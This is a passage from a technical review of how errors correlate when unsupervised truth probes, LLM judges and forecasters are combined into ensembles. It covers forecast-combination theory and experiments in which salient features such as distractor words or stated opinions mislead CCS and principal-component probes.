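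Repeated answers from a single model can be worth even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 529 questions that call for a rough calculation of a quantity, and measured each error in powers of ten. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, which makes 30 answers worth 1.10 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on every question, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

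The answers to any given question were independent. They were correlated across questions because a model tended to miss each question in the same direction and by a similar amount every time. Answers from different models correlated at 0.591, so 30 of them would be worth 1.65 independent answers.

### The best weights for two members

An equal average wastes information if one member is more accurate than another. Bates and Granger worked out the best weights in 1969, in *The Combination of Forecasts*, where they combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. Suppose that neither member is biased, that the better one has error spread $\sigma_1$ and that the worse one has error spread $\sigma_2$. If the worse member gets weight $w$ and the better one gets $1-w$, the combined error has variance

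$$(1-w)^2\sigma_1^2 + w^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the optimal weight of the worse member:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive. The numerator is negative when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller spread to the larger one ($\rho > \sigma_1/\sigma_2$), so the worse member should then get a negative weight. The table shows this for a worse member whose spread is 1.5 times that of the better one. The better member's mean squared error is 1.

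| Error correlation | Best weight for the worse member | Error with best weights | Error of a plain average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 0.9 | −0.64 | 0.78 | 1.49 |

A negative weight moves the combined score outside the range of the two original scores. With a correlation of 0.9, scores of 0.70 from the better member and 0.60 from the worse one combine to 0.76. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) explain in *Too similar to combine?* that this makes sense because two highly correlated members usually err in the same direction, and the worse one tends to err further. The gap between their scores therefore indicates which way to correct the better member's score, and by how much.

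In the row where the best weight is zero, the worse member's error behaves like the better member's error plus unrelated noise, so its score adds nothing useful. Chan and Pauwels (2015) prove in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?* that, for any number of members, no weights that sum to one can beat the best member if every other member's error is the best member's error plus unrelated noise.

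Optimal weights are also very sensitive to small differences in accuracy when two members' errors are highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.95, two equally accurate members should each get a weight of 0.5. If the spread of one member's errors is 10% larger, its best weight falls to $-0.375$. A small mistake about the members' accuracy can therefore produce a poor combination.

### When a plain average beats the better member

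A plain average sets $w = 1/2$. It beats the better member if

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{4} < \sigma_1^2$$

Dividing by $\sigma_1^2$ and writing $r = \sigma_2/\sigma_1$ turns this into $r^2 + 2\rho r - 3 < 0$, which holds when

$$r < \sqrt{3+\rho^2} - \rho$$

If two members' errors are independent, their plain average beats the better member as long as the worse member's spread is less than 1.73 times the better's. This limit falls to 1.30 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.05 at 0.9, so members with highly correlated errors must be almost equally accurate for a plain average to help.

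Averaging leading language models' forecasts can beat the best model even when their errors are strongly correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, making the three equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters. Part of this correlation comes from the events themselves, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast turns out too low. The models' Brier scores were 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182 respectively (lower is better). Together with the reported biases and correlations, these scores imply a Brier score of about 0.150 for the plain average, 7% better than Claude alone. Uncorrelated errors with the same biases would have given about 0.066.

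As an ensemble grows, the variance of its average score approaches $\rho\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of each member's errors and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. A single member beats the average of a very large ensemble if its own spread is below $\sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma$. At a correlation of 0.8, a spread 11% smaller than the others' is enough.

### The ambiguity decomposition

An average has one guarantee that a majority vote lacks. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that for scores $f_i$, non-negative weights $w_i$ that sum to one and a weighted average $\bar f$,

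$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \sum_i w_i (f_i - y)^2 - \sum_i w_i (f_i - \bar f)^2$$

The first sum is the average squared error of the members. The second is the ensemble's ambiguity, which measures how much the members disagree. The identity follows from writing $f_i - y$ as $(f_i - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$, squaring it, and taking the weighted sum. The cross term disappears because the weighted deviations from $\bar f$ sum to zero.

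For example, three members might score a true statement 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The ambiguity is 0.06. The average score, 0.6, has a squared error of 0.16, which is 0.22 minus 0.06.

Ambiguity cannot be negative, so the ensemble's squared error never exceeds its members' average squared error. It can still exceed the best member's, which is only 0.01 in the example. The ensemble beats the best member over a whole dataset only if the ambiguity is larger than the gap between the members' average error and the best member's error. Lower squared error also doesn't guarantee more correct verdicts. If three members score a true statement 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10, two of them are correct at a threshold of 0.5, but the average of 0.37 is not. The average still has a lower squared error, 0.39, than the members' mean of 0.43.

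A user without labels can measure the ambiguity but not the members' errors. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the ambiguity is a lower bound on the members' average squared error. Members that disagree strongly must therefore be inaccurate on average, but members that agree closely could have any level of error.

Aitchison and colleagues used this decomposition in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) to explain which models are most useful in an ensemble of forecasters. They had five models forecast 113 Metaculus questions, then tested all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among them with at most three from any one model. The best combination took two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, while removing GPT-5 or Gemini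 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model, but its forecasts differed most from those of the other frontier models.

All five models had similar accuracy, so how much they disagreed could determine the result. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best team using the known outcomes of the same questions, which a user without labels could not do. Disagreement alone would be a poor guide, because a member that answers at random disagrees with every other member.

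### Biases that every member shares

Suppose that every member's score contains the same bias $b$, so that $f_i = y + b + u_i$, where $u_i$ is the member's private error. Any weights that sum to one give

$$\sum_i w_i f_i = y + b + \sum_i w_i u_i$$

If every score has the same bias $b$, the average has it too. Negative weights do not help, because they can correct a common error only if some members have more of it than others. A median also keeps the bias, because adding $b$ to every score adds $b$ to the median.

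If $b$ is the same for every statement, it shifts all scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. A few labelled examples are usually enough to correct it. A bias that varies between statements is more harmful. For example, if every member gives higher scores to confidently worded statements, the average ranks the false ones too high.

The effective number of votes, $n_{\text{eff}}$, reflects only the part of the bias that varies, because correlation ignores constant shifts. If the members share a constant bias $b$, their average has a mean squared error of $b^2 + \sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ can make an ensemble look better than it is. In Spiro's study, all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging them could not cancel the bias.

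Fortuna and Bertalanič found both kinds of bias. All 15 of their models overestimated on average, so a consensus of the 15 was as biased as a typical member. If the biases had been independent, the consensus would have reduced them by a factor of 3.87. A linear correction fitted to questions with known answers removed this overall bias but not the errors specific to each question. Letting five copies of a model discuss their answers did not remove those errors either. Three rounds of discussion reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93%, but reduced the variance of the question-specific errors by a median of only 0.9%.

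According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), an ensemble of infectious-disease forecasting models achieved a 34% improvement, but unbiased models with uncorrelated errors would have achieved 97%.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Bates and Granger's weights extend to any number of members. If $\Sigma$ is the matrix of all error variances and covariances and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the optimal weights are

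$$\mathbf{w}^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

Forecasters do not know $\Sigma$, but they can estimate it from past errors, as Clemen and Winkler (1986) describe. In practice, weights computed from that estimate often do worse than equal weights. Stock and Watson (2004) named this the forecast combination puzzle, the repeated finding that simple combinations "outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods" (quoted in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, 2015).

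The most common explanation is that estimating the weights adds error. With $m$ members and $T$ past outcomes, estimation raises the expected squared error by a fraction of roughly $(m-1)/T$. Consider two members with independent errors, one with a spread 10% larger than the other's. Optimal weights would lower the squared error of a plain average by only 0.9%, so a forecaster needs about 110 past outcomes before estimated weights match the plain average. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits this explanation to Smith and Wallis, who showed that equal weights can be more accurate than estimated ones when the optimal weights are close to equal.

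The optimal weights are less valuable than they appear. If all members are equally accurate and all pairs are equally correlated, equal weights are optimal. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, cites bounds by Elliott showing that the possible gain from optimal weights is often too small to make up for the error in estimating them. Economic relationships can also change, so weights fitted to past data may work poorly in the future.

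Part of the puzzle may come from noisy comparisons. In simulations by Chan and Pauwels that compared only five forecasts, a plain average of two flawed models seemed to beat forecasts from the true process more than 40% of the time, but fewer than 4% of the comparisons were statistically significant. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that standard tests generally cannot distinguish combinations that use the same models with different weights, because variation in the forecasts can be much larger than the effect of the weights.

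Language-model forecasters show a similar pattern. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging five forecasts was much more accurate than using one, but averaging 15 was only modestly better than averaging five. It also reports that medians and trimmed averages did about as well as plain averages.

Unequal weights sometimes do better than equal ones, however. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) found that weights inversely proportional to recent error improved on the equal average and cut the worst-case loss from 9.7% to 2.8%. These weights stayed close to equal except where one forecaster was clearly better. Radchenko and colleagues allowed moderately negative weights, with a lower limit tuned on past data. For forecasts from a European Central Bank survey, this beat equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20%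 for unemployment.

All these methods learn from outcomes, which a user of label-free estimators doesn't have. The user can still measure the variance of the difference between two members' errors from unlabelled scores, because the truth cancels in $f_1 - f_2 = e_1 - e_2$. This variance is the denominator of Bates and Granger's formula. The numerator is the covariance between the better member's error and that difference, and measuring it requires knowing the better member's error. Krogh and Vedelsby proposed learning weights partly from unlabelled data, but they still took each member's error from labelled examples. Methods that learn weights from agreement alone must instead make assumptions about how the errors arise.

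Without labels, users default to equal weights, whether or not those weights suit the members being averaged. An economist who starts with equal weights will eventually notice if one forecaster is far worse than the rest, but a user without labels may keep including a member that makes every result worse.

### Selecting answers by their average score

Shared errors do more harm when a system searches for answers with high scores. Developers often sample several responses from a language model, have other models judge them, and keep the response with the highest average score. A response can win because it is good or because the judges overrate it. With more responses, it is more likely that at least one will be badly overrated.

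Afrin and Shihab analyse this case with a model in which each judge's score is the response's true quality plus an error. With $n$ judges of equal error variance and no fixed differences in their leniency, the expected disagreement is

$$E[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{n-1}{n}(1-\rho)$$

The disagreement and the variance of the average error add up to $\sigma^2$, the error variance of each judge. Disagreement therefore measures how much error averaging has removed, but not how much is left. For example, five judges with a disagreement of 0.08 might be independent and each have an error variance of 0.1, which gives the average an error variance of 0.02. They could also each have an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, which gives the average an error variance of 0.92.

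No analysis of the scores can solve this problem without further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any function $h$ of the response to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error, which leaves the scores unchanged. For example, if all judges give long responses an extra 0.3 points, their scores look the same as if long responses really were 0.3 points better. Truth estimators have fewer such alternatives because truth takes only two values, but one set of scores can still fit two different accounts of which statements are true.

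Measuring the error that judges share requires an outside reference. If that reference is imperfect, its mistakes enter every judge's measured error and look like shared error. Two references whose errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors would fix this, but such references may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab found that scores from two reference judges from different model families correlated at 0.42 on maths problems and at −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

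They also bound the harm from selection. If $v$ is the variance of the average error, the errors are roughly normal and average to zero, and the system picks the best-scoring of $K$ responses, the expected overestimate of the winner's quality is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

With 32 responses and judges whose error variance is 1, the bound is 2.63 for a single judge. Five judges with independent errors lower it to 1.18, but five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 lower it only to 2.04, and an unlimited number of such judges only to 1.86. The bound keeps rising slowly as the number of responses grows. The same reasoning would apply to a model trained to produce statements that an ensemble of truth estimators rates as true.

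In one experiment, four judges from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. Compared with a single judge, they reduced the overestimate of the winning response from 1.19 to 0.80 for one response generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. They helped less with finding the best available response, as the quality lost by not choosing it fell only from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

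A second experiment used maths problems with checkable answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems, and five judges scored them. The plain average of the scores picked a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the judge that had seemed best on separate data. A perfect selector would have reached about 37%. Afrin and Shihab also tried taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement and weighting by estimated covariances, but none of these rules measurably beat the plain average.

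## How a salient feature makes estimators err together

A salient feature is a property of the inputs, such as political leaning, that is prominent in a language model's internal activity. Label-free estimators that read the same model often pick up the same salient feature, and they then make the same mistakes wherever that feature disagrees with truth, even if they use different algorithms or random starting values.

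### Why an objective without labels can find the wrong feature

An objective without labels can describe truth only through properties that truth should have. CCS relies on one such property, that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) notes that we would expect this of any binary variable, not just truth.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss places no restriction on which questions get the answer "yes". Take any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to every question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, and define a probe by

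$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

The two probabilities always sum to 1, so the consistency term is 0. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is 0 too. This probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is $h(q_i)$.

Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers probes that are less than fully confident. Any probe can be made to follow an arbitrary rule without changing its loss, by replacing $p$ with $1-p$ in both halves of each pair where its verdict differs from the rule's. For example, a pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term is 0.01 in both cases. The original confidence term does change, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1, so they used a symmetric version that rewards both equally. With that version, choosing the run with the lowest loss gives no reason to expect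 that the probe tracks the truth.

The theorems prove that misleading probes exist, but not that training will find them. CCS normally uses linear probes, which can express a feature only if the model represents it along some direction in its activations. Among the features that qualify, training tends to find those with high variance. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) defines salience as high variance and shows that it goes together with low CCS loss. The probe converts a score $z$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If a direction gives the halves of a pair scores of 4 and −4, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, and the loss is close to zero. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 give 0.62 and 0.38, with a confidence loss of 0.14. Larger weights could reduce that loss, but a probe that starts with small weights will usually reach a low loss sooner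 along the high-variance direction. The principal-component probe picks the direction of highest variance by definition.

*Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) had already reported a similar effect in image models trained to recognise two altered copies of one picture as the same. A few bits of easily learned information shared by the copies could suppress or even prevent the learning of other features.

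### How a feature survives the subtraction of averages

It is not obvious how a feature can mislead CCS if it is identical in both halves of a contrast pair. If both halves end with the word "banana", their difference should contain no trace of it. Laurito and colleagues explain that a model may also represent combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of two features is present. Suppose that half the pairs end with "banana" and half with "shed", and that some direction in the activations has these values:

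| Answer in the text | Text ends with "banana" | Text ends with "shed" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "positive" | +1 | −1 |
| "negative" | −1 | +1 |

The "positive" texts and the "negative" texts each average 0, so subtracting the averages changes nothing. The two values in each pair are opposite, as CCS requires. The "positive" half is high in every banana pair and low in every shed pair, so a probe along this direction classifies all banana pairs one way and all shed pairs the other.

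Truth has the same structure, because the claim that a film review is positive is true of favourable reviews and false of unfavourable ones. Replacing "banana" and "shed" in the table with "favourable" and "unfavourable" therefore gives a table of truth values. Subtracting averages over the whole dataset removes neither feature, and the more prominent one is likely to determine the probe's outputs.

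### Experiments with random words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three language models: T5-11B, a version of it trained to follow instructions, and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They compared CCS, the principal-component probe and k-means clustering, which sorts the differences within pairs into two groups. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A random half of the prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". On Chinchilla, the principal-component probe, k-means and CCS all fell to about 50% accuracy on the reviews, which is chance. The first two sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and many CCS runs identified that word with 100% accuracy. A supervised probe still classified the reviews well, so the activations did contain the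 right answer.

The effect varied with the task and model. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, the principal-component probe and k-means still did well on Chinchilla, but some CCS runs found the topic and others found the added word. The instruction-trained model was less affected.

The second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert at classifying film reviews with whom everyone agrees, and gave her opinion of the review, randomly set to positive or negative. On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. The instruction-trained model showed a similar effect only after her opinion was repeated about five times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes might just detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than track Alice's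 beliefs.

In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice identifying topics correctly except when a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the text in question. On company texts, almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. The principal-component probe and k-means were mostly accurate, so adding a different algorithm would have helped in this case.

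Farquhar and colleagues also measured how often CCS and the principal-component probe agreed. Two independent methods with accuracies $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ would agree with probability

$$\alpha_1\alpha_2 + (1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)$$

which is 68% if both are right 80% of the time. The two probes agreed more than this for every dataset and model tested. Any excess over the formula is twice the covariance between the methods' error indicators, so their errors were positively correlated throughout. A salient feature would produce this pattern, but so would questions that are hard for both methods.

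Laurito and colleagues later repeated the experiments on six newer, mostly smaller models and confirmed the main effect, but found some of it weaker. These are their average accuracies on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

| Distraction | CCS | Principal-component probe | Supervised probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random word | 53% | 51% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 68% | 85% |

The random words did as much damage as before. Alice's opinion also lowered accuracy, but only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed it. On the other models it was often a distraction, though a weaker one than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice on any of three models, and CCS remained accurate on all three. Canavan and colleagues later tested a wider range of methods and found that more salient features generally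 did more damage.

A probe that follows a random word and a probe that has learned nothing both score 50%, but the difference matters in an ensemble. Probes that follow the word make identical errors, while the errors of probes that have learned nothing can be unrelated.

### A model of truth, feature and noise

A simple model makes the effect on an ensemble explicit. Let $t$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one. Let $f$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the salient feature. Member $i$ gives the statement the score

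$$s_i = a_i t + b_i f + \varepsilon_i$$

and answers "true" if the score is positive. The truth weight $a_i$ and the feature weight $b_i$ are positive, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the member's private noise.

When the feature and the truth agree, the first two terms have the same sign, so the member is right unless the noise is large. When they disagree, the first two terms add up to $(a_i - b_i)t$, which has the wrong sign if $b_i$ exceeds $a_i$. So with little noise, a member that weights the feature more than the truth errs on exactly the statements where the feature and the truth disagree.

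If this is true of every member, they all make the same errors, and the correlation between any two members' errors is 1, so neither voting nor averaging can help. If the feature agrees with truth on 80% of statements, each member is 80% accurate, and so is an ensemble of any size. A new random seed or algorithm helps only if it produces a member that puts more weight on truth than on the feature.

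When members differ only because of noise, combining them can reduce accuracy. Suppose that every member has $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each member is almost always right where the feature and the truth agree, and the noise gives it a 16% chance of being right where they disagree. If they agree on 80% of statements, a single member is 83.1% accurate, a majority vote of five is 80.6% accurate, and the vote of a very large ensemble is 80% accurate. Averaging scores has the same limit, because it cancels the noise and leaves $t + 2f$, which always has the sign of the feature.

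The salient feature is a common cause of the kind Dietrich and Spiekermann describe. The members' errors in this example are independent once both $t$ and $f$ are fixed. If only $t$ is fixed, an error by one member means that the feature probably disagrees with the truth, so the other members are probably wrong too. The error correlation is about 0.80, even though the members have separate noise.

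### When voting and averaging give different answers

Some members may follow truth while others follow the feature. The next example has five members and no noise. The last column gives each member's score for a true statement whose feature points towards "false".

| Member | Truth weight | Feature weight | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
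| 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Three of the five members answer "false", so the majority vote is wrong. The average score is $+1$, so averaging gives the right answer. For a false statement whose feature points towards "true", the signs are reversed, but the vote is still wrong and the average still right. When feature and truth agree, all five members are right. The vote therefore matches the feature on every statement. The average is always right, but so are members 1 and 2, so it only matches the best member.

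A vote follows truth if most members weight truth more than the feature, while an average follows truth if the members' total weight on truth exceeds their total weight on the feature. Here those totals are 13 and 8, so the average follows truth.

The average is right only because the two members that follow the truth have larger scores, and the size of a score can depend on the scale a method happens to use. If members 3 to 5 report their scores on a scale more than $8/3$ times as large, the average becomes wrong even though their verdicts stay the same. At three times the scale, for example, their scores become −3 and the average falls to −0.2.

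Members that follow a salient feature may well have larger scores in practice, because such a feature produces large differences in activations. Scores vary most along the first principal component, so a plain average over several components gives the most influence to the most salient feature.

Rescaling every member's scores to have the same variance removes this advantage, but it does not guarantee the right answer. In the example, if the feature is unrelated to truth, rescaling turns the scores into 0.78 for the first two members and −0.45 for the other three, and the average remains just above zero. If the feature weights of members 3 to 5 were 3 instead of 2, rescaling would change the average from 0.4, which gives the right answer, to −0.07, which gives the wrong one.

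Without labels, a user cannot tell whether to trust the vote or the average. The model is symmetric in $t$ and $f$, so the members would produce the same five columns of scores if their truth weights were (1, 1, 2, 2, 2) and their feature weights were (5, 5, 1, 1, 1). The vote would then follow truth, and the average would follow the feature.

### Test data that hide the feature

If a feature agrees with truth on every test statement, an estimator that follows the feature scores as well as one that follows truth. A test can distinguish the two only if it includes enough statements where the feature and truth disagree.

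For example, suppose the feature agrees with truth on 98% of the statements from which a developer draws a test set. An ensemble member that follows the feature will score about 98%. A random test set of 100 statements has a 13% chance of including none on which the feature and truth disagree, in which case the member gets a perfect score. If the feature agrees with truth on only 60% of the statements the estimator is later used on, the member's accuracy falls to 60%. The accuracy of an ensemble of such members also falls to 60%, and its members still agree with each other on every statement.

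Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the word or opinion at random, so that it matched the right answer about half the time. That requires knowing which feature to vary, and a real dataset may contain one that nobody has noticed.

### Widely held false beliefs

Common belief is probably the hardest feature to separate from truth. It agrees with truth on most statements, and it agrees with the labels on nearly every labelled statement, because the labels come from people. Someone has to know the right answer before a test set can include statements that most people get wrong, but label-free estimators are most useful where nobody knows it.

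Logical checks do not easily separate the two either. A person who believes a statement usually rejects its negation, so a feature that represents common belief satisfies the requirement behind CCS. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same problem for methods that use further consistency properties, because the beliefs of any fairly coherent person or group will satisfy those too. They also note that keeping track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people think helps in predicting internet text, which is a reason to expect language models to represent such beliefs.

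Standard language model training may not favour truth over a consistent falsehood. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability a model gave the correct solution with the total probability it gave all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

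When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters, though smaller models showed no preference for it. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter, not to a preference for falsehood. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each solution, where the correct solution's share was 55.6%. These models are much smaller than those people normally probe, and the experiment measured their outputs, not their internal features. But the results suggest that a model can learn a consistent error about as easily as the truth.

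ICM's 90.9% accuracy on the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA may be weaker counterevidence than it seems, because Shrivastava and colleagues point out that some of that accuracy may come from leaked information. The consistency rule required answers to the same question to get the same label if their correct labels matched. If one wrong answer was obviously wrong to the model, the rule could force the correct label onto less obvious wrong answers. The misconceptions in TruthfulQA are also well known as misconceptions, so a model has probably read corrections of many of them. A false belief that nobody has yet corrected would be harder to detect. Shrivastava and colleagues also warn that their simple methods may fail where consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong.

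Using several language models may not remove this common cause. If their training texts contain the same false belief, each model may represent it prominently, and estimators built on different models can then make the same error.

### Concepts that are not salient

Wen and colleagues included mutual predictability in ICM partly to avoid the weakness that Farquhar and colleagues had found in CCS. Mutual predictability rules out arbitrary labellings, because a model cannot predict labels that follow no pattern it recognises. But it does not distinguish truth from other concepts that the model applies consistently, since those could also produce predictable labels.

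The test with poems about the sun was designed to expose this limit. Llama 70B was prompted only to judge which poem was better. No method could have inferred a preference for the sun from that prompt, so ICM's failure does not show that it is worse than other label-free methods. In the model above, the truth weight is zero and another feature, perhaps Llama 70B's own standard for a good poem, determines the labels. Repeated runs could then agree with one another on nearly every pair and still be right only half the time.

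Another experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that ICM's errors are not random. ICM's labels worked substantially better as demonstrations in a prompt than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. They suspect this is because ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the errors also come from that understanding, and a second estimator that uses the same model is likely to repeat many of them.

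### How often truth is the salient feature

The main reply is that truth is often the most salient feature. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proposes that this is because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to claim that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first statement as false can predict the second better, so training rewards it for representing truth. The same reasoning suggests that if a false belief appears mainly in otherwise reliable texts, alongside true statements, this kind of training signal would do little to mark it as false.

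There is also direct evidence of salience. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) plotted the activations of two Llama 2 models along their top two principal components and found that true and false statements clearly separated. The first component for statements about cities also separated true from false statements in several other datasets. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found a truth direction in small language models from pairs of closely matched true and false statements, using labels only to decide which end means "true".

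However, the datasets in *The Geometry of Truth* that gave this clear separation varied little in sentence structure, subject matter or anything else except truth. They show that truth can be salient when few other features vary. Even in these datasets, the direction separating true from false statements was not always the same. In the smaller model, the direction for statements that one number is larger than another was opposite to the direction for statements that one is smaller.

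Burns and colleagues provide evidence from more ordinary datasets. Their probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other tasks, slightly above the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same task. A feature peculiar to one dataset would not transfer like this. They also placed wrongly answered questions at the start of each prompt. This reduced the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prompt's unusual format, rather than the false answers, may have caused the drop.

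ICM can also find an answer that most people miss. Wen and colleagues gave it pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. It was right about 80% of the time, as accurate as a model trained on correct labels, while five human annotators averaged 60%. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the same kind of model scored about 75% when asked directly with a better-formatted prompt, so much of this success did not depend on ICM.

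Whether truth is salient can depend on the prompt as well as on the model and the data. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla to judge answers from TruthfulQA, with and without an instruction to interpret the questions literally and avoid common myths. The instruction made the label-free probes more accurate. Laurito and colleagues repeated the test with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements that includes many common misconceptions. The instruction raised the accuracy of the principal-component probe from 66% to 79%, while a supervised probe scored 81% with either prompt. The activations contained the answer with both prompts, but the instruction made it easier to find without labels. A user with no labels would have had to guess which prompt had worked better.

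## Experiments that combine unsupervised truth probes

Truth may be one of a model's most salient features but not the most salient. A principal-component probe uses only the direction of highest variance, which may track political leaning, but one of the next hundred directions may track truth. Canavan and colleagues hoped this was the case, so they built ensembles and compared them with single methods, mostly on datasets where another feature competes with truth.

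### Tasks with a competing feature

The experiments on salient features used the pretrained version of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. In the maths task, each prompt shows a GSM8K problem with one correct and one wrong solution, and the estimator has to judge the claim that response 1 is more correct than response 2. Canavan and colleagues then pick one of the two solutions at random and attach a distraction to it. In one version, a professor in the prompt gives that solution's answer; in another, the solution has extra punctuation; and in a third, it is written in the past or future tense. Because the choice is random, a method that follows the distraction scores about 50%.

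Two other datasets already contain competing features. LIAR consists of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Civil Comments consists of comments from news sites, with labels for properties such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. The prompt asks about one property, and a method without labels can identify which property to find only from the prompt.

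Canavan and colleagues also tested two difficulties that don't depend on a competing feature. Ctrl-Z contains sequences of ten computer commands, some of which download and run mock malware. They used training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. Another dataset mixes GSM8K solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false, to test whether a method is less confident about the opinions. They used both models for Ctrl-Z and only the larger one, Llama 3.1 70B, for the dataset with opinions.

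### Consensus weighting

Each ensemble has 128 or 256 linear probes, all on the same layer of the same model. The probe directions are either random or the leading principal components of the differences within contrast pairs. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* points out that random probes can reach fairly high accuracy, and recommends comparing CCS with them instead of with guessing.

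Consensus weighting orients these members the same way, one at a time. The user labels the training set with the next member and compares its labels with those of the ensemble so far. If the two sets of labels agree on more than half of the examples, the member gets a weight of $+1$. Otherwise it gets $-1$, which reverses its scores. The user then adds the member's weighted scores to the ensemble.

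A small example shows how this can settle on the wrong feature. Suppose a training set has ten statements, half of them true, and a salient feature agrees with truth on six. The table gives each probe's scores for true statements, where a positive score means "true". The signs are reversed for false statements.

| Probe | Score where feature and truth agree | Score where they disagree | Agreement with ensemble so far | Weight | Ensemble's two scores afterwards |
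| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +5 | −3 | none yet | +1 | +5, −3 |
| 2 | −3 | +1 | 0 of 10 | −1 | +8, −4 |
| 3 | −4 | −2 | 4 of 10 | −1 | +12, −2 |
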